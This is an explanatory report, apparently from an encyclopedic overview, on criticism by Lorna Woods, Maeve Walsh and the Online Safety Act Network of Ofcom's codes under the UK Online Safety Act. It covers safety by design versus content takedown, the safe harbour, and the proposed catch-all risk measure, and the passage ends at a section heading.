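# Carnegie UK critiques of Ofcom's implementation of the Online Safety Act

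## Who the critics are and how the Online Safety Act works

The Online Safety Act 2023 (the Act) is a UK law that requires online services, such as social networks and search engines, to assess and reduce the risks of illegal content and content harmful to children. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, enforces the Act and writes codes of practice, which recommend measures that providers can take to comply. Some of the people who developed the idea behind the Act argue that Ofcom has turned a law about how services are built and run into a list of fixed measures focused on content.

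The criticism of Ofcom's codes comes from Lorna Woods and Maeve Walsh, two former associates of Carnegie UK, and from the Online Safety Act Network (the Network), the civil society group they lead. It can be called the Carnegie UK critique because the idea behind it took shape at that charitable trust, but it is not a current Carnegie UK position. The trust ended its work on online harms on 26 October 2023, the day the Act became law and two weeks before Ofcom published its first draft codes.

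### A duty of care for social media

William Perrin, a former civil servant and a driving force behind the creation of Ofcom, and Woods, a professor of internet law at the University of Essex, took their idea to Carnegie UK in January 2018 and offered to write it up for free. In February, Perrin and Woods (2018) promised in *Can Society Rein in Social Media?* to produce a full proposal for regulation, "most likely" with a duty of care at its heart, and by May they had settled on that approach.

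A duty of care, such as an employer owes to staff, is a legal duty to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. In *Reducing harm in social media through a duty of care* (2018), Perrin and Woods likened a social network to an office, a bar or a theme park, and thought this a better guide for the law than the usual comparison with a publisher. In such places the law sets the goal of preventing harm and lets the owner choose the means, because nobody could write a rule for everything that might happen there. An owner who takes enough care meets the duty even if some harm occurs. An unstaffed complaints system is therefore much stronger evidence that a social network has failed in its duty than a single vile post.

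Their model was the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. The Online Safety Act Network, in its *Response to the Australian Government's Statutory Review of the Online Safety Act* (June 2024), used the Aberfan disaster of 1966 to explain the appeal of a general duty. The disaster killed nearly 150 people in a Welsh mining village, but safety legislation at the time protected only mine workers. No worker was harmed at Aberfan, so the law did not cover the disaster.

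Woods and Perrin (2019) revised their proposal in *Internet Harm Reduction*. They dropped their original threshold of about a million users, partly because people working with children had told them that terrible harm could occur on small networks. Even the smallest sandwich shop, they noted, has to follow food hygiene rules. They also withdrew their suggestion that individuals should be able to sue under the duty, and they added codes of practice. The codes would emerge from a repeated cycle in which the regulator and the industry agree how to measure a harm, measure it, spend money on reducing it and measure again. Woods and Perrin doubted that traditional statutory codes, with their lengthy consultations, could keep up with the industry. Parliament later chose codes close to the traditional kind.

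Three months afterwards, Woods and Perrin (2019) brought the work together in one report, *Online harm reduction*. They called their approach "systemic rather than content-based" and based part of their case on the precautionary principle, the idea that a regulator may act on good evidence of harm before science has settled the cause. They also wanted Ofcom to be the regulator. The critics therefore got the regulator and the codes they had asked for, and their complaint is about what Ofcom put in the codes.

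The model quickly won support. Carnegie UK Trust later told Parliament that two parliamentary committees had endorsed it before April 2019, when the government published its Online Harms White Paper with a duty of care at its centre. The bill then took more than four years to become law. Walsh, another former civil servant, had joined Perrin and Woods in autumn 2018. *Meet Maeve Walsh* (Bowie, 2024) describes how she built an informal alliance of children's charities and groups working on abuse, extremism and fraud, while the three of them briefed MPs and peers of all parties. They did not get everything they wanted, as the government removed a large part of the bill dealing with harms to adults in autumn 2022.

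The Act only partly follows the 2018 proposal. Part 3 imposes "duties of care", in the plural, and section 1 lists services that are "safe by design" among the Act's aims. But each main safety duty applies to a kind of content that the Act defines, such as illegal content, whereas Perrin and Woods had wanted a general duty covering any harm a provider could reasonably foresee. The Online Safety Act Network itself called the result a hybrid, and said that a regime which begins by defining content tends to lead discussion towards taking content down. Some of what Woods and Walsh dislike in Ofcom's codes may therefore come from the statute, and Ofcom can't be blamed for that part.

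### The Network and its backers

Sarah Davidson of Carnegie UK announced the end of the programme on the day of Royal Assent. In *Online safety and Carnegie UK*, Davidson (2023) wrote that the trust believed other organisations were better placed to make sure the legislation worked as intended. Woods and Walsh would carry on through the Network, with support from Reset, a former partner of the trust. Carnegie UK's *Online harms resource page*, which archives the programme, calls Woods and Walsh "former associates" and lists no paper on Ofcom's codes.

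The University of Essex announced the Network, later renamed the Online Safety Network, on 10 November 2023, the day after Ofcom published its first drafts (*Essex law experts to help implement landmark Online Safety Act*, 2023). Walsh directs it, and Woods is its principal adviser. It analyses Ofcom's proposals, circulates a newsletter and helps charities answer consultations that many of them would struggle to read in full. In *The Online Safety Act*, Walsh (2026) counted more than 80 organisations and individuals as members, from the largest national charities to individual academics.

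The Network's backer, now called Reset Tech, is itself a campaigning organisation. It started in 2019 with money from two philanthropies, the Sandler Foundation and Luminate, according to Reset Tech's *Building an Internet that works for people*. It lobbies for technology regulation and funds other groups that do so. This backing is relevant, but less so than it would be for a disputed set of data, because anyone can check most of the Network's legal argument against the text of the Act. Walsh told Bowie that the Network had a "very collaborative and constructive relationship" with Ofcom, and that she would keep going as long as somebody would fund her.

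In February 2024, more than twenty organisations and experts signed the Online Safety Act Network's statement *Ofcom's illegal harms consultation*, which remains the most compact version of the critique. The signatories included Reset, Woods with her university's name, and "William Perrin, Carnegie UK Trust". Perrin was a trustee, and the affiliation most likely just identifies him, as Woods's does her. The trust had closed its programme four months earlier, and his signature is weak evidence that it had taken a view on the drafts. The statement also doesn't represent every member of the Network, which had over 60 at the time.

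### From risk assessment to enforcement

The Act covers search services and "user-to-user" services that have links with the UK. A user-to-user service is one where a user can come across what another has posted. A hypothetical example is a discussion forum that lets strangers send each other private messages.

The forum must first carry out a "suitable and sufficient" risk assessment under section 9 of the Online Safety Act, recording in writing how its service could expose people to illegal content or help someone commit a crime. It must consider each kind of priority illegal content separately. Priority offences are those that Parliament listed as most serious, including terrorism, child sexual abuse and fraud. The forum must also consider its user base, algorithms, functions, business model and the severity of the potential harm, and take account of the risk profiles that Ofcom publishes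 for services of its kind. Before making any significant change to its design, it must assess the effects of that change. Suppose the forum finds that fraudsters use private messages to approach new members.

Safety duties come next, and section 10 of the Online Safety Act contains the ones for illegal content. The forum must take proportionate measures, in how it designs or operates the service, to do the following:

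- prevent people from encountering priority illegal content;
- mitigate and manage the risk that someone uses the service to commit or facilitate a priority offence;
- mitigate and manage the risks of harm that its own assessment identified.

The provider must also run proportionate systems designed to minimise how long priority illegal content stays up, and to take down any illegal content swiftly once it knows of it. The duties apply across the whole service, including the design of its functions and algorithms. The findings of the risk assessment and the provider's size and capacity are both relevant to what is proportionate, so both sides of the later argument about cost can find support in these factors. For services that children are likely to use, sections 11 and 12 likewise require a risk assessment and then protective measures.

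Ofcom's codes of practice recommend measures for meeting these duties, including what the forum could do about its fraudsters. Section 41 of the Online Safety Act requires Ofcom to issue one code on terrorism, another on child sexual exploitation and abuse, and one or more for the remaining duties. A separate code covers fraudulent advertising. Before issuing a code, Ofcom must consult a long list of people, including representatives of providers, users, children and victims. It then submits the draft to the Secretary of State, who lays it before Parliament. Either House has 40 days to reject it. If neither does, Ofcom issues the code and it comes into force 21 days later.

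The Secretary of State can direct Ofcom to modify a draft code on grounds such as national security or public safety, but cannot require Ofcom to include a particular measure. Parliament can only accept or reject the draft it receives. Ofcom therefore chooses the measures, which is why the critics criticise Ofcom rather than ministers or Parliament. Ofcom must keep each code under review and can amend or replace one by repeating the same procedure, or a shorter one for minor changes.

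Section 49 gives the forum a choice. It can take the measures in the code that are relevant to a service of its kind, in which case the law treats it as complying with the duty in question. Lawyers call this a safe harbour. The Online Safety Act Network's *OSA Codes of Practice* explains that Ofcom will not then take enforcement action against the provider for breach of that duty. Because nobody has to follow a code, the forum can instead do something else, such as stopping new accounts from messaging strangers for a week. It must then pay particular regard to users' freedom of expression and privacy, and it bears the risk that Ofcom finds the alternative inadequate. Ofcom, if it later examines the forum, must consider whether the alternative covers all the relevant areas of the service and, where appropriate, protects those rights.

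Either way, the provider must keep records. Ofcom's *Record keeping and review guidance* lists what providers must write down: the risk assessment, the code measures they have taken and, where they have departed from a code, what they did instead and how that fulfils the duty. They must also review their compliance regularly and after any significant change to the service.

Ofcom can fine a company that breaks its duties up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to the government's *Online Safety Act* explainer (2025). In extreme cases it can ask a court to make payment firms, advertisers or internet providers stop dealing with a site, and senior managers can be prosecuted if they fail to ensure that their company answers Ofcom's requests for information. In May 2026 Ofcom fined the pornography company Youngtek Solutions £500,000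 for having no age checks and another £100,000 for answering an information request late, according to the law firm Reed Smith's tracker *UK Online Safety Act 2023*. Providers with no safeguards are easier to penalise, and the critics worry more about a provider that has taken every recommended measure and still runs a dangerous service.

### The timetable

Ofcom is putting the Act into effect in phases. In the House of Commons Library briefing *The Online Safety Act*, Woodhouse (2026) expects full implementation by mid-2027.

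| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 October 2023 | The Act receives Royal Assent |
| 9 November 2023 | Ofcom publishes draft illegal harms codes for consultation |
| May 2024 | Ofcom consults on protecting children |
| 16 December 2024 | The illegal harms codes go before Parliament |
| 17 March 2025 | Ofcom can enforce the illegal content duties |
| 24 April 2025 | The children's codes go before Parliament |
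| 25 July 2025 | The child safety duties take effect |
| 2025 and 2026 | Ofcom works on amendments to the codes |

Section 43 of the Online Safety Act gave Ofcom 18 months from Royal Assent to submit its first codes on illegal content and children's safety, with a single extension of up to a year if it published its reasons. The children's codes reached Parliament one day before the 18 months ran out.

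The signatories of the Online Safety Act Network statement had already made three main complaints in February 2024, when the illegal harms codes were still drafts. They argued that Ofcom had taught providers to judge individual items of content, although the Act requires them to run safe systems. They objected to codes made up of fixed measures that a company can tick off, and wanted companies to be held responsible for whether the risks they had identified actually fell. They also disputed how much evidence Ofcom needs before it recommends a measure. Ofcom had not defined its threshold, and it seemed to them to set it very high for anything the industry was not already doing.

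## Regulating systems or judging items of content

The Network complains that Ofcom taught providers to judge posts, when the Act requires them to run safe systems. For example, suppose the hypothetical forum adds a recommender system, which is software that picks the posts each member sees. It favours posts that attract many replies. Posts selling stolen card details do, so the system shows them to thousands of people.

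A forum can deal with illegal posts individually. Members report posts or software detects them, and a moderator decides whether each one is illegal and removes those that are. By then some people have usually seen them. A systemic approach starts with the recommender instead. The forum could test it before launch, give replies less weight, or hold back posts from new accounts for a few days. These measures don't require anyone to decide whether a particular post is illegal, and they also cover future posts.

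The two approaches overlap. A moderation team is itself a system, and a forum can't tell whether its recommender spreads fraud without some idea of what fraud looks like. The critics would keep takedown. The Online Safety Act Network's *Full response to Ofcom’s consultation on protecting people from illegal harms online* (February 2024) calls it "the end of the road", because the harm has already happened, and argues that better design should be the starting point.

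### Safety by design in the Act and in Parliament

The Network built its case on the text of the Act. Under section 1, which the government added in the House of Lords in July 2023, the duties on providers "seek to secure" services that are safe by design. Section 10(4) applies the illegal content duties "across all areas of a service" and lists eight areas in which a provider must take measures if it is proportionate to do so. Content moderation, including takedown, is one of these areas. The others include terms of use, user support, staff policies, and the design of functionalities, algorithms and other features. Under Schedule 4, Ofcom's measures must also be compatible with a set of objectives, including that providers design and operate services to protect users from harm.

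Lord Parkinson, the minister who took the bill through the Lords, gave peers the same impression. When he introduced section 1, he told them that companies would have to limit the risk of harm through the features they chose and how they built them. In April 2023 he had said the duty to prevent people from encountering illegal content "could include upstream design measures" as well as ways of identifying content once it appears. In July he promised that platforms would not face penalties for "making the wrong calls on pieces of illegal content", since Ofcom would judge their systems and processes.

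This is good evidence of what the government told Parliament, but weaker evidence of what Ofcom had to do. The Network overstated section 1 when it described it as including a duty on providers to make their services safe by design. Section 1 explains the purpose of duties elsewhere in the Act and imposes none of its own. Section 10(4) does bind providers, but it doesn't rank the eight areas. Ofcom's *Introduction, our duties, and navigating the Statement* acknowledges that Ofcom must include measures on each of them. A code with many measures on moderation and only a few on design could meet that requirement and still disappoint the peers who had listened to Lord Parkinson.

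### The Illegal Content Judgements Guidance

The critics found their clearest example in Ofcom's Illegal Content Judgements Guidance, which the Act requires Ofcom to publish to help providers judge whether content is illegal. The test in section 192 is whether a provider has "reasonable grounds to infer" that the content amounts to an offence, using all the relevant information reasonably available to it. For each offence, the guidance covers the conduct, state of mind and defences involved.

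Woods, in *Ofcom's Illegal Content Judgements Guidance*, accepted that the Act constrained Ofcom but argued that the draft of November 2023 was narrower than it had to be. Ofcom wrote in the draft that providers must take illegal content down, but the Act requires a user-to-user service to operate a proportionate system designed to have that effect. People who design such systems have to think about kinds of content, in bulk and in advance. They may be able to use signals that a moderator looking at one post would miss, such as how often and when someone posts, which could help to identify harassment. Woods pointed out that section 192 refers to "kinds" of content, and thought this left Ofcom room to cover both system design and the moderation of individual posts.

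Woods also objected to the focus on criminal conduct. Ofcom had proposed that when someone reposts content, the state of mind that matters is usually the reposter's. Woods read the Act as requiring a link between the content and an offence at some stage, not a new offence by each person who shares it. On this reading, an intimate image first posted without consent would still be linked to the original offence when someone else reposts it.

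The third disagreement was over the standard of proof. Ofcom agreed that "reasonable grounds to infer" is a lower bar than the criminal courts' "beyond reasonable doubt". Woods wanted the test to follow the civil standard, the balance of probabilities, under which something is proved if it is more likely than not. Woods also thought Ofcom had been inconsistent. For articles used in fraud, Ofcom told providers to ask whether the article had any possible use other than fraud. For cyberflashing (sending someone an unwanted picture of genitals), Ofcom thought the sender's intent would be hard to infer, but did not explain why.

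Ofcom published its reply with the final guidance in December 2024. *Protecting people from illegal harms online* (2024) shows that Ofcom conceded several results but very little on principle. Providers can now infer intent in most cases of cyberflashing. The reposter's state of mind still matters, but for intimate images a provider can infer that the reposter had no reasonable belief in consent, unless there is evidence that they took steps to check. That should lead to much the same removals as Woods's reading of the law. On the standard of proof, Ofcom said it had no power to depart from the Act, which requires reasonable grounds to infer that "all elements" of the offence are present. It also disagreed with Google's argument that a provider should infer illegality only where a court could reasonably be expected to do so.

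Ofcom was less willing to change its position on patterns of behaviour. It said it had no evidence of how patterns of posting in harassment differ from those in political activism, commerce or dating. It also thought that drawing conclusions from a person's connections would interfere with all users' privacy and freedom of association. These are serious objections to calling a post illegal because of who its author knows, but they answer less well Woods's main point, which was about how to design a system.

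Ofcom agreed that the Act creates "a systems and processes regime", and insisted that it does not regulate how providers treat individual items. But it argued that steps for complying with the safety duties belong in the codes, because it could not enforce them through guidance. It added that a provider need not use the guidance at all, since it can write terms and conditions that ban everything illegal in the UK and moderate against those. Ofcom expected many providers to do this at least in part. Woods had anticipated this argument, arguing that the definition of illegal content sets the scope of the illegal content duties and so affects even a provider that relies on its own terms. Woods is right, but Ofcom's reply still has some force. Parliament asked for guidance on judging content, which will inevitably discuss items, so whether Ofcom neglected design depends mainly on the codes.

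### The design measures Ofcom included

Ofcom describes its aims in terms its critics might use. *Our approach to developing Codes measures* states that the Act requires providers to put safety by design "at the heart of their platforms", and Ofcom promised in its *Overview* of the December 2024 decisions that the measures would "embed safety by design".

The measures against grooming support that description best. Ofcom recommended that, by default, the services concerned hide children's profiles, locations and connections from other users, leave children out of lists of suggested contacts, and block direct messages to children from accounts they aren't connected to. This makes it harder for an abuser to find and approach a child, and nobody has to decide whether a message amounts to grooming. Ofcom also recommended tools for blocking and muting other users, and better testing of algorithms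 by some providers.

Many of the other measures deal with finding and removing content. They include properly resourced moderation teams, easier reporting, and hash matching, in which software compares uploaded files with digital fingerprints of known child sexual abuse material. In the volume on Ofcom's decisions about service design and user choice, four chapters cover moderation, two cover settings and functionalities, and one covers recommender systems, according to Ofcom's *Summary of each chapter*. Chapter counts are a crude measure of emphasis, but these are roughly consistent with the Network's criticism.

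The code would have given the hypothetical forum only a little help with its recommender. Testing might reveal that a planned change would spread more fraud, but the code did not recommend giving replies less weight or holding back posts from new accounts. The 5Rights Foundation (2024), a children's rights charity, similarly told Ofcom that the draft relied too much on measures that take effect after the fact. Its first assessment of the final version, *Holes not fixed*, listed safety by design among the remaining gaps. One of the additions Ofcom proposed in July 2025, stopping illegal content from going viral, comes much closer to addressing the forum's problem (WiredGov, *Ofcom sets out additional safety measures under the OSA regime*, 2025).

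### Users' speech and victims' rights

The Network attributed Ofcom's caution partly to a one-sided view of human rights. In *Ofcom's approach to human rights in the illegal harms consultation*, it argued that Ofcom had thought mainly about the freedom of expression of people who post, and had hardly considered the rights of the people they harm.

The Network took its examples from Ofcom's consultation. Ofcom had decided against recommending cumulative risk scoring, in which a service adds up warning signs. It saw the method's benefits for tackling fraud, terrorism and child sexual abuse, but had limited evidence and worried about mistaken action against users. It described blocking an account as a significant interference with the user's freedom of expression, and the Network found no mention of the rights that blocking might protect. Ofcom also said there could be a "chilling effect" if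 users avoided services that moderate content more effectively. The Network thought a better example was abuse driving women and members of minorities out of public discussion, since they lose freedom of expression too.

The legal argument rests on the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds Ofcom as a public body. No Convention right has automatic priority over another, and a state can breach some of them by failing to protect people. In *K.U. v Finland*, someone placed a sexual advertisement on a dating site in the name of a 12-year-old boy, and the European Court of Human Rights found that Finland had no effective system to protect him. In *Volodina v Russia (No 2)*, it found a violation because the authorities had not acted against a man who made fake profiles of his former partner and sent her death threats. These cases establish that victims have rights Ofcom must weigh, but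 they don't settle whether a code should recommend account blocking or risk scoring, because the court was considering whether a state had protected someone, which can usually be done in more than one way.

Ofcom replied in its final statement that it had started from Parliament's decision to protect users from illegal content. It said it had sought a "fair balance" between that protection, including the human rights of those at risk, and the rights of users, providers and other people. Although this recognises victims' rights, Ofcom's general account of the Convention discusses only privacy, expression, religion and association, and leaves out the bans on inhuman treatment and forced labour that the Network had raised. Some of the emphasis on speech comes from the Act, because section 22 requires providers to have particular regard to users' freedom of expression and privacy when they choose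 safety measures. Ofcom also announced that it would consult in spring 2025 on banning accounts that had shared child sexual abuse material, one of the measures the Network had criticised it for omitting.

### The children's codes

The critics' case is harder to make against the children's codes of April 2025, because two of their central measures deal with how a service works. Recommender systems on services that pose enough risk should keep the most harmful material, such as pornography and posts encouraging suicide, out of children's feeds and give less prominence to other harmful material, such as violent content. The riskiest services should also use highly effective age checks.

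Both measures change the service before a child sees anything, but they still depend heavily on types of content. To filter a feed, the provider has to work out which posts are likely to belong to a listed type. A feed that keeps a 13-year-old scrolling until three in the morning would pass the filter if each post were harmless. This arrangement comes from the Act rather than Ofcom, because the Act defines the kinds of content from which providers must protect children.

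Woods and Walsh welcomed much of the draft in *Protection of Children Consultation* (July 2024). They called the age checks and recommender measures "significant steps forward", and saw signs in parts of the draft that Ofcom was leaving providers to work out what they had to do. They also welcomed a warning that providers should not drop existing protections.

Woods and Walsh worried that age checks, in their view the only substantive new protection for children, were a single point of failure. A company that keeps children out also has less reason to redesign its service for them. Changing a recommender comes quite late in the design process, and they wanted safety testing to start earlier and cover more of the service. They also pointed out that Ofcom had identified risks to children from livestreaming, location information, large group chats and disappearing messages without proposing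 a measure for any of them. In July 2025, Ofcom proposed protections for children who livestream. The final codes kept the recommender measures and age checks, and Woods later cited the age checks as evidence of how closely Ofcom had stuck to the wording of the Act.

### The risk of removing too much

Other critics have the opposite worry, that the Act makes private companies decide what is legal and that companies facing large fines will remove too much. Peers from several parties raised this in July 2023 while debating the clause on illegal content judgements. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, told Ofcom that the draft guidance threatened freedom of expression. Google, X, Humanists UK and Global Partners Digital were among those who warned that providers would remove lawful content. Ofcom answered that the problem came mostly from Parliament's definition of illegal content. It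 added that providers are free to ban lawful content and that Ofcom has no power to stop them.

Some examples appeared soon after the child safety duties took effect in July 2025. In *Unintended consequences of the Online Safety Act for lawful participation*, Irandoost and Parry drew a House of Lords committee's attention to findings by BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team. X had restricted a video of a man searching rubble in Gaza for his family, although it showed no bodies or graphic images. It had also restricted footage of a parliamentary speech about grooming gangs that anyone could watch on Parliament's own site. X lifted the restriction on the Gaza video after BBC Verify contacted the company. These posts were restricted rather than deleted, and a few cases selected by journalists can't establish how common such mistakes are, but they illustrate what can go wrong when a company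 has to sort a huge number of posts by type.

The Network could reply that this is an argument for regulating systems, because a forum can give replies less weight without deleting anyone's posts.

 

Design measures can also hide lawful posts, however, and users may never find out that their posts reached fewer people, whereas they can complain if a post disappears. The lower standard of proof that the Network favours would also lead providers to classify more posts as illegal, including some that are lawful.

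### The Lords evidence of November 2026

Woods returned to the subject on 3 November 2026 in oral evidence to the Lords Communications and Digital Committee, which was examining how the Act had worked. Woods admitted making assumptions, "which perhaps proved unfounded", about how far Ofcom would go without an explicit steer in the legislation. The codes concentrate on effective takedown and highly effective age checks, both of which the Act specifically requires. Woods suggested that the regulator had perhaps been "at sea".

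This is a kinder explanation than the Network gave in 2024, and it fits the text of the Act quite well. Section 10(4) mentions the design of algorithms, but only as an area in which providers must take proportionate measures. The Act is more specific about takedown, where it describes the required result, and about age checks, where it names the method. Woods still did not want Parliament to start again, because a new law would give companies less reason to comply with the present one and enforcement had only just begun.

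Damian Collins, who chaired the parliamentary committee that examined the draft bill and was briefly the minister responsible for it, accused Ofcom of misreading section 10. He said Ofcom had told the Lords committee in writing that platforms have no proactive obligation to scan for illegal content. He argued that a duty to prevent people from encountering such content means a company must look for it rather than just wait for complaints. He contrasted the Act with Canada's new Safe Social Media Act, which expressly rules out an obligation to scan.

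The government's description of the law gives Collins some support. In *Internet*, a ministerial answer about sexual offences online, Lloyd (2026) stated that services must act against illegal content "both proactively and in response to notifications". But services can act proactively without scanning for illegal posts. Lord Parkinson had told peers that upstream design could help to meet the same duty, and the forum's decision to hold back posts from new accounts would count as proactive. Ofcom has also recommended scanning in some cases, most clearly in its hash matching measure.

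Collins told the committee that he did not disagree with Woods, but their complaints would lead to different codes. Scanning finds individual items, so a code that satisfied Collins could involve more of the item-by-item judgement that Woods had criticised in the draft guidance. It would also worry Big Brother Watch much more than a change to a recommender system would.

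## Fixed measures or a duty to reduce risk

The Online Safety Act Network also objects to the form of the codes, and would do so even if every measure in them dealt with design. Its February 2024 response called Ofcom's approach "rules-based" and "tick-box". It said Ofcom had added measures one at a time, wherever it had enough evidence, without considering how a company should make a service safe once it knows the risks. A rules-based code lists steps to take. The Network wanted an outcome-based requirement, which states the result, such as reducing a risk the provider has identified, and lets the provider decide how to achieve it.

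### The gap between risk assessment and measures

The safe harbour in section 49 of the *Online Safety Act* makes it matter more that the codes are a list of steps. It protects a provider that takes the recommended measures, even if they do not cover the risks in its own assessment. In a February 2025 Commons debate on the Act's implementation, one MP gave this as the reason gaps in the codes matter.

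Suppose a livestreaming service lets anyone, including teenagers, broadcast live video while viewers comment. In its risk assessment, the company finds that viewers sometimes urge distressed teenagers to hurt themselves on camera. It adopts every applicable measure in the draft codes. It trains moderators, sets up a complaints system, checks ages, filters children's feeds, and lets users block each other and turn off comments. Some of this helps, but none of it changes how live broadcasting works. A moderator may reach the stream too late, and a distressed teenager may not think of turning off the comments. The company has identified a serious risk without changing the feature that creates it, yet the law still treats the company as complying with its safety duties.

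The Network looked for gaps of this kind throughout the drafts. For an annex to its 2024 response on the children's codes, *Gaps between Ofcom’s analysis of causes and impacts of online harm*, it took the features that Ofcom's own risk registers linked to harm and searched the codes for measures that dealt with them. These are some of the results:

| Feature | Illegal harms linked to it (of 15) | Types of content harmful to children linked to it (of 9) | Draft measures to prevent harm |
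|---|---|---|---|
| Livestreaming and live audio | 9 | 7 | None |
| Hashtags | 5 | 8 | None |
| Editing images and video | 9 | 4 | None |
| Encrypted messaging | 10 | 3 | None |
| Direct messaging | 15 | 6 | User controls, and safer default settings for some children |
| Recommender systems | 11 | 8 | In the children's codes only |

The figures are rough. The annex's summary links livestreaming to seven types of content harmful to children, but its detailed table lists only four: suicide and self-harm, abuse and hate, violence, and harmful substances. According to the same table, Ofcom's moderation measures do cover live video, because Ofcom defines it as content. A count of links also doesn't measure how much harm a feature causes. The main point still holds, because Ofcom had identified livestreaming as a source of risk but proposed nothing aimed at the feature itself until mid-2025.

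The measures in the illegal harms codes relate to the duties on safety, reporting and complaints, so the safe harbour doesn't protect a provider that has neglected its risk assessment. Ofcom could still act against the livestreaming company if its assessment were careless or dishonest, but the gap remains when the assessment is honest. Providers can go further than the codes, as Ofcom pointed out, but the company would have to pay for the additional protection and would be no safer from enforcement.

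Several charities, including the children's charities Barnardo's and the NSPCC, warned Ofcom that providers might withdraw protections that the codes don't mention. If the livestreaming company already made new accounts wait a week before broadcasting, it could drop the rule. It would have to assess the change first and might record a higher risk, but it would stay inside the safe harbour. The 5Rights Foundation feared a "race to the bottom". The duties were not yet in force, so this was a prediction.

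Some companies disliked the fixed measures too. Airbnb told Ofcom that if the codes were too prescriptive, a provider might adopt the recommended measure instead of investing in something more effective. Google, Meta and TikTok also found some measures too prescriptive. The companies wanted more freedom to choose their methods, which the Network was willing to give them if they became responsible for the result.

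### The proposed catch-all measure

As a remedy, the Network proposed one additional requirement for services of all sizes, which it called a "stop-gap, catch-all measure". It would apply while Ofcom gathered evidence for more specific measures. The Network drafted three-part wording for the illegal harms codes.

The first part was product testing. While designing a feature, a provider would test whether it was likely to contribute to harm, and would use the results in its risk assessment. Ofcom's draft guidance expected this mainly of larger services. The Network thought that every provider should run tests, of a kind suited to its resources. The livestreaming company might have tried live comments with a small group of adults before launch and noticed viewers goading the broadcasters.

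Under the second part, the provider would take measures to address the risks in its assessment and record its decisions. It could add tools, redesign the feature, limit access to it or, if the risk was severe enough, withdraw it. The livestreaming company could turn off comments on teenagers' broadcasts or let only approved followers watch them. In its *Consultation response form* on the children's codes, the Network added extra moderation and prescreening to the options. A livestreaming service could come close to prescreening by delaying each broadcast by a minute.

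The third part was monitoring. The provider would choose how to measure whether its response had reduced the risk, and use the results in its next assessment. The livestreaming company might track how many teenagers' broadcasts led to reports of viewers encouraging self-harm. If the number didn't fall, the company would have to account for this in its next assessment and respond again.

For illegal content, the second part would have added little to the law, because section 10 already requires proportionate measures to mitigate the risks a provider has identified. It would mainly have affected the safe harbour. A company that took no action on livestreaming would have lost that protection, because it would no longer have taken every recommended measure.

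The draft wording did not specify how much a provider had to do or how far the risk had to fall. A company could have nominally responded to the risk by displaying a warning above the comment box. In summarising its proposal, the Network asked for measures proportionate to the size and type of service, in line with best practice. The wording it offered for the codes did not mention proportionality, although Schedule 4 requires Ofcom to consider it.

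### Ofcom's reply

In May 2024, well before it finished the codes, Ofcom acknowledged the concern that providers could count as compliant despite risks identified in their own assessments. The Online Safety Act Network quoted this acknowledgement in its full response on the children's codes. Ofcom answered the concern in December 2024, in its chapter on developing code measures.

Ofcom first said it had "no discretion" over the safe harbour, because Parliament had decided that following the codes amounts to compliance. Ofcom is plainly right about this. The Children's Coalition (2025) called for the removal of the safe harbour provisions, but only Parliament could remove them.

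Ofcom then cited Schedule 4, which requires measures to be "sufficiently clear, and at a sufficiently detailed level" for providers to understand what they involve in practice. It argued that a safe harbour works only if it is possible to tell whether a provider has done what the code recommends. Campaigners acknowledged the Schedule 4 requirement in a joint briefing, 5Rights Foundation's *Implementation of the Online Safety Act* (2025), which sets it out alongside the safe harbour.

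Ofcom refused to include "a generic measure" recommending that providers remove all risks. The Act requires only proportionate steps, and Ofcom has to assess the impact of each measure, which it said it could not do without knowing what compliance would involve. It thought adding "where proportionate" would not help, because a provider still wouldn't know what it had to do to enter the safe harbour.

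The Network had asked providers to respond to the risks they found, not to remove all risks, and had offered a range of responses. Ofcom's objection about clarity is still a good one. If the livestreaming company turned off comments on teenagers' broadcasts, it could not know whether that was enough until Ofcom gave its view.

Ofcom did change its governance measures. It said the amendments would ensure that providers have formal processes for accountability, reporting and audit covering the risks they manage, including those that remain after they have followed the codes. Providers should also take account of their risk assessments when they write moderation policies and design complaints systems. The livestreaming company would therefore have to track the danger to teenagers and make someone responsible for managing it. This makes the risk harder to ignore, but the company's regular reports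 could still show that the risk had not fallen.

Ofcom also denied that its codes contained only fixed steps. It described three types of measure:

- Specific measures name the action to take, as with hash matching for child sexual abuse material.
- Outcomes-based measures define a result. For example, a search service should take appropriate action so that illegal content it knows about disappears from the results or ranks lower.
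- General measures leave the provider considerable flexibility, as with setting performance targets or tracking new and increasing harms.

The Network's "tick-box" label therefore doesn't fit every measure. But the examples also weaken Ofcom's case against the catch-all. If "appropriate action" is clear enough for a search service, a measure can satisfy Schedule 4 without specifying the method. The search measure is still much narrower than the catch-all, which would have covered every risk on every service, because it concerns one kind of content and states what should happen to it.

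### Whether a process can be clear enough

Section 236 defines a "measure" to include "any system or process relevant to the operation of an internet service". In its explainer on the codes, the Online Safety Act Network had argued that Ofcom could therefore recommend a process with a stated objective and clarify it with examples of good practice. This would be most useful where Ofcom knew that a feature was dangerous but lacked the evidence to recommend a particular technical solution.

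Section 236 shows that a measure can be a process, as Ofcom already assumes in its governance measures, but not how clear the process must be. Ofcom could have recommended, for instance, that a provider list the options for each high-risk feature, adopt at least one, choose a way to measure the result and report it to the board every three months. Anyone could check whether the livestreaming company had followed these steps, but the company could follow them all and still pick the weakest option, which is the box-ticking the Network wanted to avoid. A firmer requirement to reduce the risk would prevent this, but the company could not be sure in advance that it was complying.

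Ofcom had more freedom here than its reply suggests. Ofcom says it must "have regard to" the principle that measures should be clear and detailed, which is normally a weaker obligation than having to follow a rule. Yet it wrote that a measure asking services to remove all risks where proportionate was "not possible within the framework of the Act". Deciding how much clarity is enough is partly a matter of judgement, and Ofcom acknowledged that choosing between types of measure "requires a degree of judgement from us". The Act gave Ofcom good grounds for rejecting the catch-all measure as drafted, but did not prevent it from recommending a narrower process, such as testing live features before launch.

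The reply did not persuade the critics. After the final codes were published, Woods, Perrin and others signed the Online Safety Act Network's *Statement on Ofcom's Illegal Harms Code of Practice*, which argued that Ofcom had chosen a restrictive interpretation and then used it to justify inaction. The statement also criticised Ofcom for offering no other way to close the gap between risk assessments and measures. Perrin signed this time as a member of the Network's advisory council, with no mention of Carnegie UK.

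### The case for precise rules

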